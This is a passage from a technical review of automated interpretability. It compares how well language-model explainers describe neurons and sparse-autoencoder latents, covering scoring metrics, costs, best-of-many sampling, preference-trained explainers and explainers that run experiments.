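Current models can easily read 400 excerpts, ten times as many as EleutherAI's prompt includes. At the 2024 price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 360 extra excerpts would cost about 3.5 cents per latent, the same as 2,300 tokens of reasoning. For a latent with a rare second use, that money would be better spent on excerpts than on reasoning. For the food latent, the extra excerpts would probably have added more of the same evidence that Llama had already overlooked.

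## Larger and newer explainer models

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored higher on average when a more capable model wrote them, but that even GPT-4 did worse than human contractors. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores improved slowly as the explainer got larger.

The neurons probably limited the scores more than the explainer did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average neuron in layer 10 had a simulation score of 0.147. OpenAI's team then searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The search optimized directly for a high score, which inflates the second figure, but the difference still shows how much the score depends on the unit being described. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since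 later studies use much stronger explainers and mostly describe latents.

### A plateau in 2024

In July 2024, EleutherAI compared descriptions of GPT-2 latents written by several models and by one of its researchers. Each model described 350 latents, and the researcher described 35. More capable models wrote better descriptions, and open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI called the models' descriptions similar to the researcher's, but the researcher's average score comes from a tenth as many latents, so its standard error is about three times as large as a model's.

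Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B and published these medians:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The paper concludes that a larger explainer helps but that the benefit "tends to saturate". It does seem to saturate on fuzzing and detection, where Claude and the 70B model score within 0.01 of each other.

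The gap between the two Llama models is less certain than it looks, because the 8B model has the same figures as explainer and as scorer. Claude's figures differ between the roles, so Paulo and colleagues did test them separately for that model. Both 8B rows may come from a single run in which the small model wrote and scored the descriptions. If so, some of the 0.06 gap in fuzzing is due to worse scoring.

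The embedding score avoids this problem because a separate small network computes it, regardless of which Llama model is the explainer or scorer. It rises from 0.64 with the smaller Llama model to 0.67 with Llama 70B, which is decent evidence that explainer size matters. It rises again to 0.70 with Claude, a difference of a little over twice its standard error if Claude and Llama 70B both described all 500 latents in the testbed. The plateau therefore holds for the other two scores but perhaps not for this one.

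Paulo and colleagues suggest that Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. The scorer may also have lowered Claude's score. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly a text expresses a concept, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.3 70B, quantised to 4 bits, agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear cases but on only 32 percent of those it rated as partial. With a scorer that has this weakness, a better explainer could write conditions that separate clear cases from near misses and still score little or no higher.

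### People as explainers

The human in the table did about as well as the two stronger models on fuzzing and detection. The human described only 100 latents, so the median fuzzing score has a standard error of nearly 0.02, which is too large to reveal small differences in either direction. But if a person and two quite different models all reach about 0.75, the limit may come from the latents, the excerpts or the test.

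The human scored clearly higher than Claude on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30. Paulo and colleagues give oddly narrow ranges for these medians. Claude's runs from 0.28 to 0.32, yet they report individual latents with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The ranges may be confidence intervals instead of quartiles. The human's range starts at 0.32, where Claude's ends, so the human's lead is probably real. The human descriptions may have identified the exact tokens better, but Paulo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

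Choi and colleagues got the opposite result for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the ones they wrote by hand. However, each automated description was the highest-scoring of 25, while the human ones had no such selection, so the comparison shows that the best of many automated descriptions can outscore a single human one.

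One of their examples also shows that a difference in score can mean little. For a neuron active on text about reinforcement learning, the automated description is "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three sample terms. The human description names the same subject and lists seven terms, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures". The automated description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. A person would call them the same answer, but the sample terms affect which tokens the simulator predicts will be active.

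Puri and colleagues evaluated Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions with measures other than simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning they were also strongly active on text unrelated to the description. Average purity was lower among the tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores than among all the neurons. They attribute this to the explainer's training on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores. Outscoring people on simulation is therefore weak evidence that an explainer writes better descriptions overall.

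People were still better than the best models at one-shot description in 2024, on at least one measure. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Three explainers on six layers

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published gains from a newer explainer. The researchers trained their own explainer and used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their top examples, as baselines. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote Neuronpedia's default descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, wrote the others.

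For each of 300 latents per layer, GPT-5.4 mini wrote ten sentences from the description alone. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the latent at more than half of the highest activation that Neuronpedia had recorded. This is a stricter form of generative accuracy than one that counts any activation above zero. The results were:

| Subject model and layer | GPT-4o mini (default) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
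|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% |

On the first four layers, both newer models beat the default by 18 to 22 points. For Llama's layer 15, He and colleagues publish confidence intervals for their own explainer's lead over the default descriptions and over GPT-5's, and both intervals imply a standard error of about two points. The newer models' gains over the default are far larger than that, but most of the differences between Claude and GPT-5 on these four layers are not. He and colleagues also report GPT-5's score on Llama's layer 15 as 54.5 percent in one table and 52.5 percent in another, so a two-point difference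 would be unsafe to interpret anyway.

The newer models did much less well on Gemma 2 27B. On layer 10, Claude gained about seven points and GPT-5 lost two. On layer 22, both gained between two and three points. One possible reason is that the default descriptions were better to begin with. He et al. attribute all the defaults to GPT-4o mini, but their own explainer, which first learned to imitate the defaults, writes phrases like "terms related to inflation" for the two smaller models and sentences beginning "The neuron fires on" for the 27B model. If it picked up that wording from the defaults, Neuronpedia probably used a different prompt, or even a different explainer, for the 27B model.

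That wouldn't explain layer 22, where every explainer scored low. The size of the SAE wouldn't explain it either, since the latents in layers 10 and 22 both come from SAEs with 131,072 latents, four to eight times as many as the SAEs for the smaller models. He and colleagues found that descriptions also got worse in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, and suggested that the latents there are harder to put into words. If the latents in layer 22 have no short description, a better explainer can't help much.

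He and colleagues also used two other scores. The input score compares five sentences written to fit the description with five written to be unrelated to it, and counts the description as successful if the first group activates the latent more on average. Averaged over the six layers, the success rate was 57 percent for the default descriptions, 68 for Claude's and 71 for GPT-5's. For the output score, they amplified the latent and asked a judge to pick the resulting text out of three sets, where guessing gives 33 percent. The averages, in the same order, were 59, 62 and 63 percent. The newer explainers were much better at describing when a latent is active but only slightly better at describing its effects, which makes sense if the explainers worked mainly from text that activates the latent.

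### A test with people as scorers

He and colleagues also ran a small test with human scorers, which doesn't depend on a language model writing suitable text. For each of 50 latents, three annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the latent and one that didn't activate it at all. They had to pick the active text, so guessing would average 25 right answers. The annotators averaged 31.0 with the default descriptions, 37.3 with GPT's and 40.7 with Claude's.

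With only 50 latents, the gap of about three between Claude and GPT could easily be chance. The gap of nearly ten between Claude and the default is much harder to attribute to chance. Because the inactive text was similar to the active text, descriptions had to be precise to tell the two apart. The result therefore suggests that newer explainers add some precision that would not improve scores if the inactive excerpts were random.

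Claude's descriptions also distinguished latents better than the default descriptions did. Among 2,000 latents from Llama's layer 15, He and colleagues found the 10 percent of pairs whose decoder directions were least alike. They then counted how many of those pairs had descriptions among the most similar 10 percent. The share was 15.9 percent for the default descriptions and 6.7 percent for Claude's. It would be about 10 percent if how similar two descriptions are were unrelated to how similar their latents are.

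### Why one study found a plateau and the other a large gain

Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while He and colleagues found that generative accuracy nearly doubled on some layers. The metric probably explains much of the difference between these findings. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a latent responds to the Dart programming language, but its default description is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from this description didn't activate the latent.

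Suppose that 5 percent of random excerpts contain code, and that 2 percent of the sentences a model writes about programming happen to involve Dart. If the scorer applies both descriptions perfectly, they get these scores:

| Description | Detection with random inactive text | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 97.5% | 2% |
| the Dart programming language | 100% | 100% |

The same improvement in the description adds 2.5 points to one score and 98 to the other. Detection could even fall if the latent were weakly active on other programming languages. He and colleagues ignore activations below half the maximum, which favors a specific description.

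Another possible explanation is that the two studies started from different baselines. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might resemble replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B, where Paulo and colleagues also found a gain. But Puri and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini were about equally good at rating text. If they are also about equally good at writing descriptions, He and colleagues found their gain above the level where Paulo and colleagues found a plateau, and progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 2025 models could be part of the reason.

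The excerpts differed too. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 excerpts from the whole activation range, while Neuronpedia's method follows Bills and colleagues in using top-activating examples. Top examples usually suggest a more specific pattern, which a strong explainer may be better able to identify. Noisier excerpts may have less of a pattern to identify.

Comparing scores across the two papers is unwise because they tested on different text. van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini describe the same latents from the same ten excerpts, with Gemini Flash scoring both. The choice of explainer accounted for 9 to 11 percent of the variance in detection scores, while the choice of text corpus accounted for 46 to 60 percent. Including computer code as one of the corpora exaggerates the effect of the corpus, and choosing explainers of similar strength reduces the effect of the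 explainer. Still, when an explainer scores higher in one paper than a different explainer does in another, the reason may be easier text.

The cleanest way to settle this would be to score the same descriptions from all these explainers on generative accuracy and on detection, running detection once with random inactive text and once with inactive text similar to the activating text. If the older and newer models' detection scores differed with similar text but not with random text, the plateau would be a product of the test.

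### Size, training and reasoning

The gain from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 can't be credited to reasoning alone, because the models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can answer with or without extended reasoning, and He and colleagues don't say whether Neuronpedia turned it on. If Claude answered directly, its results would show that the gain doesn't require reasoning, but if it used extended reasoning, reasoning could still be the main cause.

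The prompts may also have differed. Neuronpedia has accumulated its descriptions over time, and the odd wording for Gemma 2 27B suggests that its procedure changed. A different prompt or number of excerpts could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not 20.

Even a model that reasons can describe the wrong pattern. One Llama latent in He and colleagues' examples responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 described it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence full of such verbs didn't activate the latent at all. "Hates" is such a verb, so the description fits the word but is far too broad. The answer would have been easier to find if the explainer had accounted for the absence of other verbs among the marked words.

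Separating the possible causes requires explainers that differ in one respect at a time. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes close to this by training five models to describe latents from Llama 3.1 8B. The five are Llama 3.1 8B itself; the 70B version, which is much larger but had the same training regimen; the older Llama 3 8B; the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B; and Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size but had different training data. Comparing the first two isolates size about as well as is possible with public models.

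A similar test of prompted explainers could use the Qwen3 models that Jhaveri and colleagues used for Wason's game, since they come in several sizes and each can run with thinking on or off. It would also show whether larger models gain more from reasoning, which comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 can't show.

Published comparisons also lag behind the models people now use. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both more than a year old, and no comparison of explainers appears to include the strongest open-weight models or the models that now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, still uses Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Small from January 2025. Current models may well write better descriptions than GPT-5 did, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

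### Cost by model

Published estimates of the cost of writing descriptions, without scoring them, vary by a factor of almost 150:

| Explainer | Cost per million descriptions | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $160 | EleutherAI, July 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | EleutherAI, July 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | $23,500 | *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* |

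The last figure is for prompts about four times as long as EleutherAI's, so it overstates the difference between the models. Choi and colleagues' $0.046 per neuron would come to $46,000 per million neurons, but that covers generating and scoring many attempts at each description.

The price of the explainer hardly matters for a single SAE. Describing the 16,384 latents in one of the Gemma 2 9B SAEs that He and colleagues used would cost under $3 with GPT-4o mini, about $56 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $385 with GPT-5.2. At the same prices, describing the 30 million latents in the first Gemma Scope would cost about $4,800, $102,000 and $705,000, respectively.

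Switching from GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds $3,240 per million latents, while having Claude reason for 300 tokens per latent would add $4,500. Results from He et al. suggest that a stronger model is the better purchase, but they tested a newer Claude, and nobody has measured what spending the same amount on reasoning would achieve.

A project could also describe every latent with a cheap model and use an expensive one only where the first description scores badly. However, even with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection scoring costs $5,880 per million latents, more than having Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them all. With an explainer as expensive as GPT-5.2, the two-stage approach would save money if fewer than about three quarters of the latents needed a second description. If the project is scoring every description anyway, the first stage adds only $160 per million latents, and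 the approach is worthwhile with either model.

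## Sampling many descriptions and training on the best

Instead of one long attempt at a description, an explainer can make many short ones. If each attempt has a chance q of finding a unit's pattern, the chance that at least one of k attempts finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent with five attempts and more than 99 percent with 25. Researchers then need a test to pick out a successful attempt, and the choice of test determines what kind of description is selected.

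### Choosing the best of 25

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used this approach on all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons in that model can have positive or negative activations, so each one needed two descriptions. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest.

GPT-4o mini was fine-tuned on the best of its own earlier descriptions, then wrote new ones. Each new attempt used a slightly different prompt with 10 to 20 of the top examples. Before fine-tuning, the prompt also included one worked demonstration from a pool of 19. A simulator then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 held-out excerpts, and the description whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations was selected.

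They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, which predicts an activation from 0 to 10 at every token, because prompting a large model would have been too expensive. Ideally, the simulator would have been trained on accurate descriptions, but these didn't exist yet. So they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,100 neurons, used it to pick the best descriptions of 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

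For one neuron in the last layer, they publish five attempts, shortened here:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| specific terms related to technical information | 0.01 |
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

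The excerpts include "ABLE" in English, "stabilito" in Italian and "NOTABUG" in a software bug report. The rule linking them is hard to notice but easy to check, so reasoning ought to help with it. GPT-4o mini found the rule in one of five attempts without written reasoning, and that description scored best with the simulator.

### Diminishing returns and variety

The average score of the best description follows a power law in the number of attempts. With a ceiling S∞, such a law has the form

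S(k) = S∞ − b·k^(−c)

so every doubling of k shrinks the distance to the ceiling by the same proportion. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to 2,000 neurons with k up to 25, and it correctly predicted the averages for k up to 50. Differences between neurons may explain the slow approach to the ceiling. A neuron with q = 0.2 needs only a few attempts, but one with q = 0.01 has just a 22 percent chance of a good description after 25.

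Sampling works best when the attempts differ. If the scores of the attempts at one neuron are roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the best of 25 scores about

μ + 1.97s

on average. Suppose a reasoning prompt raises μ from 0.30 to 0.33 but lowers s from 0.15 to 0.12. A single description then scores 0.03 higher, while the best of 25 falls from about 0.60 to 0.57. This is the mechanism they suspected when reasoning lowered GPT-4o mini's scores, although they did not measure variety directly. A prompt that led the explainer down different lines of thought could have the opposite effect.

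Choosing the highest-scoring description also favours descriptions that scored well by luck. On 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions' scores on fresh excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average from their scores on the excerpts used to choose them, and were often lower. Automated descriptions outscored human ones by 0.61 to 0.55, and this comparison used fresh excerpts, so it avoided the problem. The human writer also benefited from selection, since they could see the simulator's scores while revising and only the best of about three descriptions per neuron counted.

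The fine-tuned simulator could still have been biased toward the automated descriptions, because its training data came from a similar explainer. With an ordinary prompted Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the scores were closer, at 0.38 for the automated descriptions against 0.34. Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from wording that suited the fine-tuned simulator.

### What 25 attempts cost

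The database cost about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174. The small simulator made it affordable to score every description. In EleutherAI's setup, by contrast, scoring cost about thirty times as much as writing.

The published token counts work out to about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens for each of the 25 attempts at each side of each neuron. Each attempt had its own prompt, so nearly all the cost of writing descriptions came from reading examples. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the money spent on 25 attempts would pay for one prompt and nearly 14,000 tokens of reasoning. Spending the same amount on each approach would allow a fair test of many short attempts against one long one. Choi and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning, but did not match their costs.

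### Training on the winners

Fine-tuning an explainer on the best of many sampled descriptions can improve its first attempts, so it needs fewer. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the best one when given the examples. They estimate that the original model would need 150 attempts to match 50 from the fine-tuned model.

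They then trained Llama 3.1 8B as an explainer on the fine-tuned model's best-scoring descriptions of 8,000 neurons. Llama scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model, but this second gain was much smaller than the first. A small open model can therefore replace a proprietary one, at least for describing neurons and by this score.

The explainer also learns whatever faults the score rewards. More attempts would not have fixed the low purity that Puri and colleagues found for many high-scoring descriptions, because every attempt was scored by the same test.

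### Rewarding the latent's activation

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer without a simulator. Their explainer also sees no excerpts. Its prompt contains a placeholder, and after the model's second layer the software adds the latent's decoder direction d to the internal state h at that position:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖d‖) · d

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The explainer is a version of the subject model, so the vector has the right number of dimensions.

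An untrained model can't make much of such a vector. The first stage of training therefore teaches it to reproduce Neuronpedia's default descriptions for 10,000 to 40,000 latents. In the second stage, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions of each new latent, and another language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The subject model reads the texts, and a candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

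s(e) = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

The highest-scoring of the six candidates becomes the preferred description. The rejected description is normally the best of those that scored at least 15 percent lower, which makes it a plausible near miss. Training skips latents whose best candidate scored too low or whose candidates all scored almost the same.

The explainer then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

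−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the explainer's probabilities for the preferred and rejected descriptions, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities from before the round began, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred description becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly training keeps the explainer close to π₀. He and colleagues ran two rounds, using the improved explainer to generate new candidates for the second.

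Averaged over the six layers on which they also tested GPT-5 and Claude, the results were:

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score | Human test (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 37.3 |
| Neuronpedia default | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 31.0 |

The explainer learned from the default descriptions but scored 21 points higher than them on generative accuracy. Imitation alone did not produce this gain. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained only to imitate the defaults had the lowest scores, and the first round of DPO then raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. Results were stable across four random seeds, with a standard deviation of about one point for generative accuracy.

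SAEExplainer's lead over Claude and GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks in the table. Generative accuracy is close to what the training rewarded, since both measure the latent's activation on texts written from a description. He et al. used different prompts for training and testing, which prevents the simplest kind of overfitting, but a description suited to one text generator will probably suit another. The output score doesn't have this problem, and SAEExplainer leads there by about five points. In the human test, its lead over Claude is three latents out of 50, which could be chance.

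Training took roughly ten hours per layer on one GPU for the smaller models, mostly to build the sets of preferred and rejected descriptions. For Gemma 2 9B, training used 15,000 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, which left fewer than 1,400 new ones for the trained explainer to describe. The method makes more sense for large SAEs, or when the goal is to improve existing descriptions.

### What the maximum leaves unpunished

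The candidate descriptions of the idiom latent might include "idioms" and "idioms in cheerful text". If mood doesn't affect the latent, texts written from either description will activate it equally, so the false condition doesn't lower the reward. If the latent is slightly more active in cheerful text, the narrower description gets a higher reward, even though the latent is active on every idiom. An extra condition lowers the reward only if it makes the text generator write fewer idioms.

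Vague descriptions can also score well under the maximum. If only 30 percent of the texts written from a description activate the latent, at least one of four will do so 76 percent of the time. The average activation of the four texts would reflect the 30 percent rate but, like the maximum, would not lower the score of a description with unnecessary conditions.

SAEExplainer's descriptions became more detailed with training. After imitation, its description of one latent was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and texts written from it never activated the latent strongly. The final description mentions shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and the cancellation and fate of ships. All the texts written from that version activated the latent strongly. At least one of the added details was clearly useful, but the perfect score doesn't show that the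 Royal Navy detail matters.

The description of the Dart latent is longer still, naming the programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A sentence that used nearly all of these reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the description is accurate. It may also show that descriptions earn higher rewards for listing triggers, which a text generator can pack into one sentence more densely than ordinary writers do. Deleting the details one at a time and repeating the test would show which are needed.

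Several of their checks bear on this problem:

- They had a model write texts that should not activate the latent, and activations on these were close to zero. But the prompt asked for texts completely unrelated to the description, so none would have contained an idiom in a gloomy passage.
- Very different latents got similar descriptions in only 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent for Claude. Invented details would lower this rate as well, because they also make descriptions differ.
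- In the human test, a false condition could mislead an annotator whenever the active text didn't meet it. This makes the high score of 43.7 the best evidence that most details were harmless. However, the active texts were all strong activations, which are the ones most likely to fit a narrow description.
- They varied the number of candidates per latent. From two to ten, generative accuracy rose while the output score fell. Their own reading is that selecting for maximum activation narrows the description and makes it less faithful to the latent's broader meaning.

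None of these checks samples ordinary text from across the latent's whole activation range and measures how much of it the description covers. A standard detection test would do that, and it could also be part of the reward. The description "Idioms in cheerful text" would then lose points for every active excerpt that wasn't cheerful.

### Explaining a model with itself

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* asks whether a model can describe its own latents better than another model can. The researchers inserted each latent's vector in place of a word in the explainer's prompt and trained several explainers to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents from Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's internal vectors had a different length, they added a trainable projection to convert between the two. They tested on 1,550 held-out latents and also on whole activation vectors, which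 none of the explainers had seen in training:

| Explainer | Similarity to Neuronpedia description | Simulation, latents | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
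| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Copy from most similar training latent | 58.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 |

"Aligned first" means the researchers had already trained the projection to turn Llama 8B's activations into the corresponding 70B ones. This alignment closed most of the gap on latents. The older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar to its successor's, did as well as the subject model.

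An explainer's familiarity with the vectors therefore seems to matter more than whether it is the same model as the one it describes. The researchers likewise conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one describes the other. In their results, a model with almost nine times as many parameters was no better at describing latents. This may not apply to explainers that read excerpts, because a larger model can read English as easily as a small one but has to learn what another model's vectors mean.

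Training was much more efficient with the subject model as the explainer. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama reached 71 percent of its final similarity score and Qwen reached 35 percent. A smaller test with latents from Gemma 2 9B gave a similar ranking, in which Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57 percent, Gemma itself 43 percent and Llama 34 percent.

Llama's descriptions also scored slightly higher on simulation than the Neuronpedia descriptions it had learned from, with 0.45 against 0.43. Mistakes in the Neuronpedia descriptions probably differ from latent to latent, so the explainer learns the patterns they share instead. In 100 cases where a judge found no similarity between the explainer's description and Neuronpedia's, the researchers attributed about 44 percent to faulty Neuronpedia descriptions and 27 percent to errors by the explainer. For example, one latent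 was active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computation, while the trained explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts.

### Bigger explainers and other subject models

*SAEVerbalizer* uses a similar method on Gemma 3 models but trains only the layers after the point where the vector enters. It first filters the Neuronpedia descriptions for quality. The best 27-billion-parameter explainer agreed with Neuronpedia, according to the judge, on 52 percent of held-out latents of the same quality as the training data and 56 percent of those that passed a stricter filter. Training on just 1,500 descriptions raised agreement on the first group from 2 to 36 percent.

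Agreement was higher for bigger models. About a quarter of the way through each network, with 12,000 training descriptions, it was 20 percent for the 1B model, 33 percent for the 4B and 48 percent for the 27B. But each model described its own latents, so the bigger models' latents may have been easier to describe.

In another experiment, the 27B explainer described the smaller models' latents through a linear adapter. It agreed with Neuronpedia on 18 percent of the 1B model's latents and 33 percent of the 4B model's, compared with 18 and 38 percent for explainers built from those models. Either the adapter lost information or size was not the main reason for the trend. In both cases, it is better to build the explainer from the subject model if that model can write descriptions at all.

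*SAEVerbalizer* acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish that a description is right. For example, one latent's strongest activations are always on the word "forever". Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the trained explainer wrote "forever", which is more precise. The explainer had never seen an excerpt, so what the excerpts had in common could not have misled it, although it learned from Neuronpedia descriptions that came from excerpts.

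In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainer models to answer any question about an internal vector. They used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and predictions of nearby words. In one test, the subject model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their explainer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. They also tried adding descriptions of latents to the training data but left them out because the results were mixed. Leaving them out may be why Activation Oracles averaged only 23 percent on generative accuracy in the tests by He and colleagues, below even Neuronpedia's defaults.

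### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and used reinforcement learning with no reference descriptions in the reward. Their explainer describes a whole activation vector h in a few short paragraphs, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the text. The reward is

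r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. After an initial stage of imitating text summaries, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the originals. Reinforcement learning raised that to between 60 and 80 percent.

The explainer still gets details wrong. For example, it may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The reward doesn't necessarily discourage this, because a king's name can help the second model rebuild a vector that represents the dynasty. Rewards based on activation and on reconstruction have a similar weakness, because a false detail that suggests the right concept can raise the reward as much as a true one.

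Nobody appears to have trained an explainer to reason before it describes a unit, so the effect of such training on descriptions of neurons and latents is unknown. SAEExplainer's prompt asks directly for "one clear, accurate explanation". The fine-tuned explainers in Choi and colleagues' work, *SAEVerbalizer* and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* learned to produce only the winning description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explainer writes paragraphs, but these are all part of the description, since the second model reads all of them.

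An explainer that reads only a vector has little to reason about, because it has no marked words to compare and no excerpts to check a hypothesis against. Training in reasoning seems more promising for explainers that read excerpts, and it could use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for o1. The winning attempt at the "ab" neuron shows that a cheap model sometimes finds a hidden pattern, and occasional successes are enough for reinforcement learning to start.

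The reward would matter as much as the reasoning. If it were maximum activation, the explainer would learn to use its reasoning to find the strongest triggers. A score on ordinary active excerpts and similar inactive ones would instead favour reasoning that finds where the latent stops being active. To show that reasoning caused a gain, researchers would also have to train a second explainer with the same reward but without reasoning, and let it use the saved tokens for extra attempts.

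## Explainers that run experiments to test their descriptions

An explainer that can run the subject model can gather evidence beyond the excerpts in its prompt. It can propose a description, write some texts that should activate the unit and others that shouldn't, measure the activations and revise the description. Reasoning can then also help it choose informative tests.

A test is informative if rival descriptions predict different results. For a narrow and a broad description, a result r changes the odds as follows:

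new odds = old odds × P(r | narrow) / P(r | broad)

Suppose an explainer has seen three cheerful idioms among the top examples and mistakenly puts the odds at 250 to 1 that the latent needs cheerful text. It then writes an idiom into an obituary, and the latent activates. If this result has a 95 percent chance under "idioms" and a 5 percent chance under "idioms in cheerful text", the odds fall to 13 to 1. A second such result makes them roughly even, and a third makes them 27 to 1 in favour of plain "idioms". Testing another cheerful idiom would not have changed the odds, because the latent should activate on it under either description.

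### From counterexamples to agents

This idea dates back to the start of the field. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons scored higher when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and then revised the descriptions using the neurons' activations on them. OpenAI said it wanted models to form, test and refine hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would.

The original descriptions needed testing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether each neuron was active on all strings that referred to the described concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

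MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, conducts an open-ended investigation instead of making a single revision, though it studies image models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives a question such as what a neuron responds to. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit existing ones and keep a log of its results. Editing is especially useful because it can change one thing at a time. If a neuron is active on an image of a dog on a beach, GPT-4V can remove the dog and see whether the activation drops.

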